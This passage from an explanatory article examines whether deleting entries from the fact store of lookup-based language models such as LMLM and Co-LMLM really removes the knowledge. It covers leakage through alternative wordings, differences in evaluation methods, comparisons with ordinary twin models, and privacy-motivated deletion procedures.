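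The results behind these averages differ widely by topic. In the Noise database about countries, the remaining entries restored 35% of the deleted answers, and 46% when the prompt was a direct question. In the Noise database about politicians, they restored none, but the model hardly ever answered correctly even with the store intact, so there was little for deletion to remove. Excluding that database raises the Noise average from 13.6% to about 21%. Two of the sports databases have the same problem.

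The 0.7% for LMLM's own database is also uncertain, because it represents four correct answers to 600 prompts, six for each of 100 facts. None of these facts leaked from the weights, but if 3% of all facts did, a sample of 100 would still contain none of them about 5% of the time. Raeesi and Roed leave testing the full database of 54.6 million triples to future work, so they evidently tested only part of it. The full database probably contains more entries that could restore a deleted answer.

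### How Washington, D.C. came back

In one of the Noise databases, Raeesi and Roed deleted the triple (United States, Capital, Washington, D.C.) and asked the model for the capital of the United States. The model made the same lookup as before, which returned "Washington, D.C." from the closest remaining entry, (Government of United States, Seat of Government, Washington, D.C.), and the model gave that as its answer.

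The deletion worked as designed. It removed only entries whose head, relation and tail all matched the deleted fact under the list of known names. That list did not include "Seat of Government" as another name for "Capital", so the entry that used it remained, though a person would see at once that it reveals the answer.

In the matching Collision database, the same deletion made the model output New York City as the capital. The closest remaining entry was (United States, Largest City, New York City). This counts as successful forgetting in the audit because the model no longer outputs the deleted answer, but a user would get a false answer instead of none.

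Raeesi and Roed also report how often the model gave the deleted answer even though no entry it retrieved stated the deleted fact. This rate matches $R$ almost everywhere, but the match isn't additional evidence, because they prove that the two must be equal when deletion has removed every known version of a fact and the weights don't supply it. The match confirms only that the deletion procedure worked as intended.

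### Why one model scores 0.11% and 38.5%

Zhao and colleagues also tested what is apparently the same LMLM model with its database disabled, and it still scored 38.5% on T-REx, much higher than the other study's 0.11%. Part of the gap comes from how each study switched retrieval off and counted right answers.

In the audit, the model still wrote a lookup when retrieval was off, and the software returned "unknown". LMLM had learned to copy whatever a lookup returns, but not to handle "unknown". After "Geri Halliwell is famous for", it may therefore write "unknown" or something vague, even if its weights could have supplied "the Spice Girls".

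Feldman and colleagues instead blocked lookups in Co-LMLM. They lowered the score of every lookup marker by 100, which made it practically impossible for the model to produce one, so it had to continue in ordinary words. This gives the model a better chance to answer from its weights. The situation is still unfamiliar to the model, because it was trained to start a lookup at most places where a fact belongs.

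Zhao and colleagues handled failed lookups in both ways. A failed lookup returned "unknown" when the model was writing biographies, while on T-REx the model continued without a lookup. They don't separately describe how they disabled the whole database. If they treated every lookup as failed, the 38.5% comes from the model continuing without a lookup, which is closer to a blocked lookup than to the audit's procedure.

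The scoring rules also differ. T-REx counts an answer as right if it appears among the first five content words, while the audit requires the whole answer to match. When the model in the audit continued texts about countries from the Base database with retrieval off, no answer matched exactly, but the output contained on average 18% of the words in the right answer. Only 4% of the words it wrote were right, so the right words were usually part of a longer text. If most of the answers were single words, the model may have named the right one in nearly a fifth of cases, all of which the audit would have scored as wrong. For facts from LMLM's own database, the average share of the right answer's words found in the output was never above 5%.

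The questions differ too. T-REx includes sentences such as "Jaideep Sahni (born 1968) is an Indian", which a model could correctly complete with "actor" without knowing the person. So 0.11% is probably too low an estimate of what the weights hold, and 38.5% is too high.

### Comparing with an ordinary twin

Testing whether facts have moved out of the weights requires comparing the lookup model, with its store removed, to an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same text. Comparing the lookup model with and without its store shows only how much the store adds. GPT-2's score on PopQA also nearly halves without its retrieved documents, but its weights are the same either way, so the drop can't mean that any knowledge has left them.

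| Model and test | Ordinary twin | Store off | Store on |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMLM, 382 million parameters: T-REx | 52.0 | 38.5 | 58.1 |
| LMLM: FactScore | 14.0 | 12.8 | 31.9 |
| Co-LMLM, 360 million parameters: T-REx | 46.3 | 27.4 | 47.4 |
| Co-LMLM: TriviaQA | 7.5 | 6.0 | 31.4 |
| Co-LMLM: PopQA | 16.2 | 13.5 | 46.5 |
| Co-LMLM: FactScore | 10.0 | 18.7 | 34.2 |
| Co-LMLM with added web text: TriviaQA | 18.6 | 9.2 | 36.9 |
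| Co-LMLM with added web text: T-REx | 50.5 | 33.3 | 54.5 |

Feldman and colleagues conclude that Co-LMLM "genuinely shifts factual knowledge from model weights to the external memory" because its scores drop when the store is turned off. On PopQA the drop is 33 points, but Co-LMLM without its store scores only 2.7 points below its twin. On TriviaQA the two differ by 1.5 points. These two tests give little evidence that knowledge has left the weights.

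These results don't show that the knowledge stayed in the weights either, because the twin trained on Wikipedia alone answers so few TriviaQA questions that there was little knowledge to move. With added web text, the twin scores 18.6, and Co-LMLM without its store scores only half as much. T-REx also shows a clear loss, of 18.9 points for Co-LMLM and 13.5 for LMLM. Training with lookups therefore seems to keep some facts out of the weights, or at least to make them harder to retrieve without a lookup.

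At all four sizes, LMLM without its database scored 74% to 81% of its twin's score on T-REx. Zhao and colleagues call their evidence on memorisation preliminary and acknowledge that some knowledge remains in the model. Their interpretation is a fairer reading of such results than the claim that the facts are now only in the store.

Without the store, however, Co-LMLM's biographies get a higher FactScore than its twin's. Its weights probably don't hold more facts than the twin's do. FactScore measures only the share of statements that are true, so a model can also raise its score by making safer claims. A model that has always looked up dates and names may write fewer of them when it can't, but Feldman and colleagues don't report how many claims each model made.

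Both switch-off procedures may also underestimate what the model knows. A lookup model was never trained to answer without its store, so some of the drop on T-REx may come from disruption rather than missing knowledge. Cheng and colleagues gave the same warning about switching off Engram, their table of vectors. Briefly training the model to answer without lookups on a separate set of facts, then testing it on the facts of interest, could reduce the problem. KARLA's training already includes failed queries, so its answers after a failed query would be a fairer measure of what its weights hold.

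### Right answers the model never memorised

A right answer with the store off may be a guess. To correct for this, one needs to know how often a model that never saw the facts would be right. Let $s_0$ be that model's score, $s_{\text{off}}$ the score of the lookup model without its store, and $s_{\text{twin}}$ the ordinary twin's score. The share of the twin's knowledge that remains in the lookup model's weights is then roughly

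$$\frac{s_{\text{off}} - s_0}{s_{\text{twin}} - s_0}.$$

For LMLM on T-REx, this gives 74% if guessing never works. But Petroni and colleagues found that always giving the most common answer for each relation scored 22% on the larger set of facts this test is drawn from. If guessing works equally often here, the share falls to 55% for LMLM and from 59% to 22% for Co-LMLM. Such estimates mean little until someone measures $s_0$ for the same questions and scoring rule, for example by training a model on text without these facts, much as TOFU does with its retain model.

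Other answers can be inferred from the question itself. LMLM's training data includes a lookup for the prefecture of "Kagoshima District, Kagoshima". An ordinary model predicted the answer, Kagoshima Prefecture, almost as well as the model with the lookup. Deleting that entry would change nothing, because the name gives the answer.

The model can also guess a deleted answer from the entries left in the store. A Base database states each fact only once, yet the model still gave 3.7% of the deleted answers. Since so little leaks from the weights, most of these must have come from entries about something else that contained the same answer. For instance, after someone deletes France's currency, the closest remaining entry may be Germany's, which is also the euro.

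Whether it matters that a model can still guess or work out a deleted fact depends on the purpose of the test. Researchers studying memorisation need to subtract lucky guesses, but for a person who wants a home address kept private, it makes no difference whether the model remembered the address or worked it out.

*Deletion Isn't Enough* (Tavakoli and Sanderson, 2026) argues that deleting a record from a system that retrieves documents may not remove the fact it contains. A privacy obligation usually concerns the fact, and the model may still restate it from memory or reconstruct it from other records it is still allowed to use. For example, if an operator deletes the record of Obama's birthplace but keeps one naming the Honolulu hospital where he was born, the birthplace can still be inferred.

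### What the audit did not cover

Raeesi and Roed did not test questions that require several steps, so their results do not cover the hospital example. A model that can combine entries would probably recover more deleted facts than one that looks up a single answer. They also tested only one model, a small one. A larger model might memorise more facts that the annotator missed and be better at inferring a deleted fact from what remains.

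The twelve test databases are also small, with 100 to 240 facts each. Their size let the researchers control which entries remained after a deletion, but it also means the percentages are poor predictions of what would happen in a real store. The 13.6% comes from databases designed to make deletion fail. LMLM's own database may contain fewer entries that cause this failure for an average fact, and more for a famous one.

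One setting probably increased the number of restored answers. Zhao and colleagues' software normally returns "unknown" when no stored entry is similar enough to the query. The audit used a fallback that returned the nearest entry however poor the match, so the model nearly always received some answer. With the normal setting, some deleted answers might not have come back, and some wrong ones, such as New York City, might have become "unknown". Raeesi and Roed did not vary this setting, but they propose testing other similarity thresholds and search programs.

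### Deleting more than one entry

They also propose deleting every entry that the search program considers sufficiently similar to the deleted one. If the deleted entry gives the US capital, this might also remove the entry for the seat of the US government. But the entry for the largest US city may be about as similar, and it would be removed although nobody asked for that. Deleting only similar entries with the same answer would keep the entry for New York City, but deleting France's currency might then delete Germany's too, since both are the euro.

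Another proposal is to store each fact once and make every alternative wording a pointer to that record, so that deleting the record removes the fact however it is worded. The program adding an entry would have to recognise when two wordings state the same fact. This would be a large task, because LMLM's database has 8.5 million relation names. It would also need care, because "capital" and "seat of government" refer to the same city in the United States but not in the Netherlands, where the capital is Amsterdam and the government sits in The Hague.

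Deletion also has to cover copies outside the main store. Tavakoli and Sanderson mention a report that OpenAI's file search returned snippets from a file that a user had deleted, which suggests that some copies derived from the file remained. They argue that an operator should turn a deletion request into an exact list of records, including duplicates and other names, before deleting anything, and keep the list so that others can check it.

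They also recommend testing permitted questions before and after each deletion. In their example, a record states that Alice has a medical condition and that Bob is her colleague. After the operator deletes the medical fact, the system should decline to give Alice's condition but still say who Bob is. It should also not mention the condition when answering the question about Bob. Direct questions about Alice's health alone would not reveal this failure.
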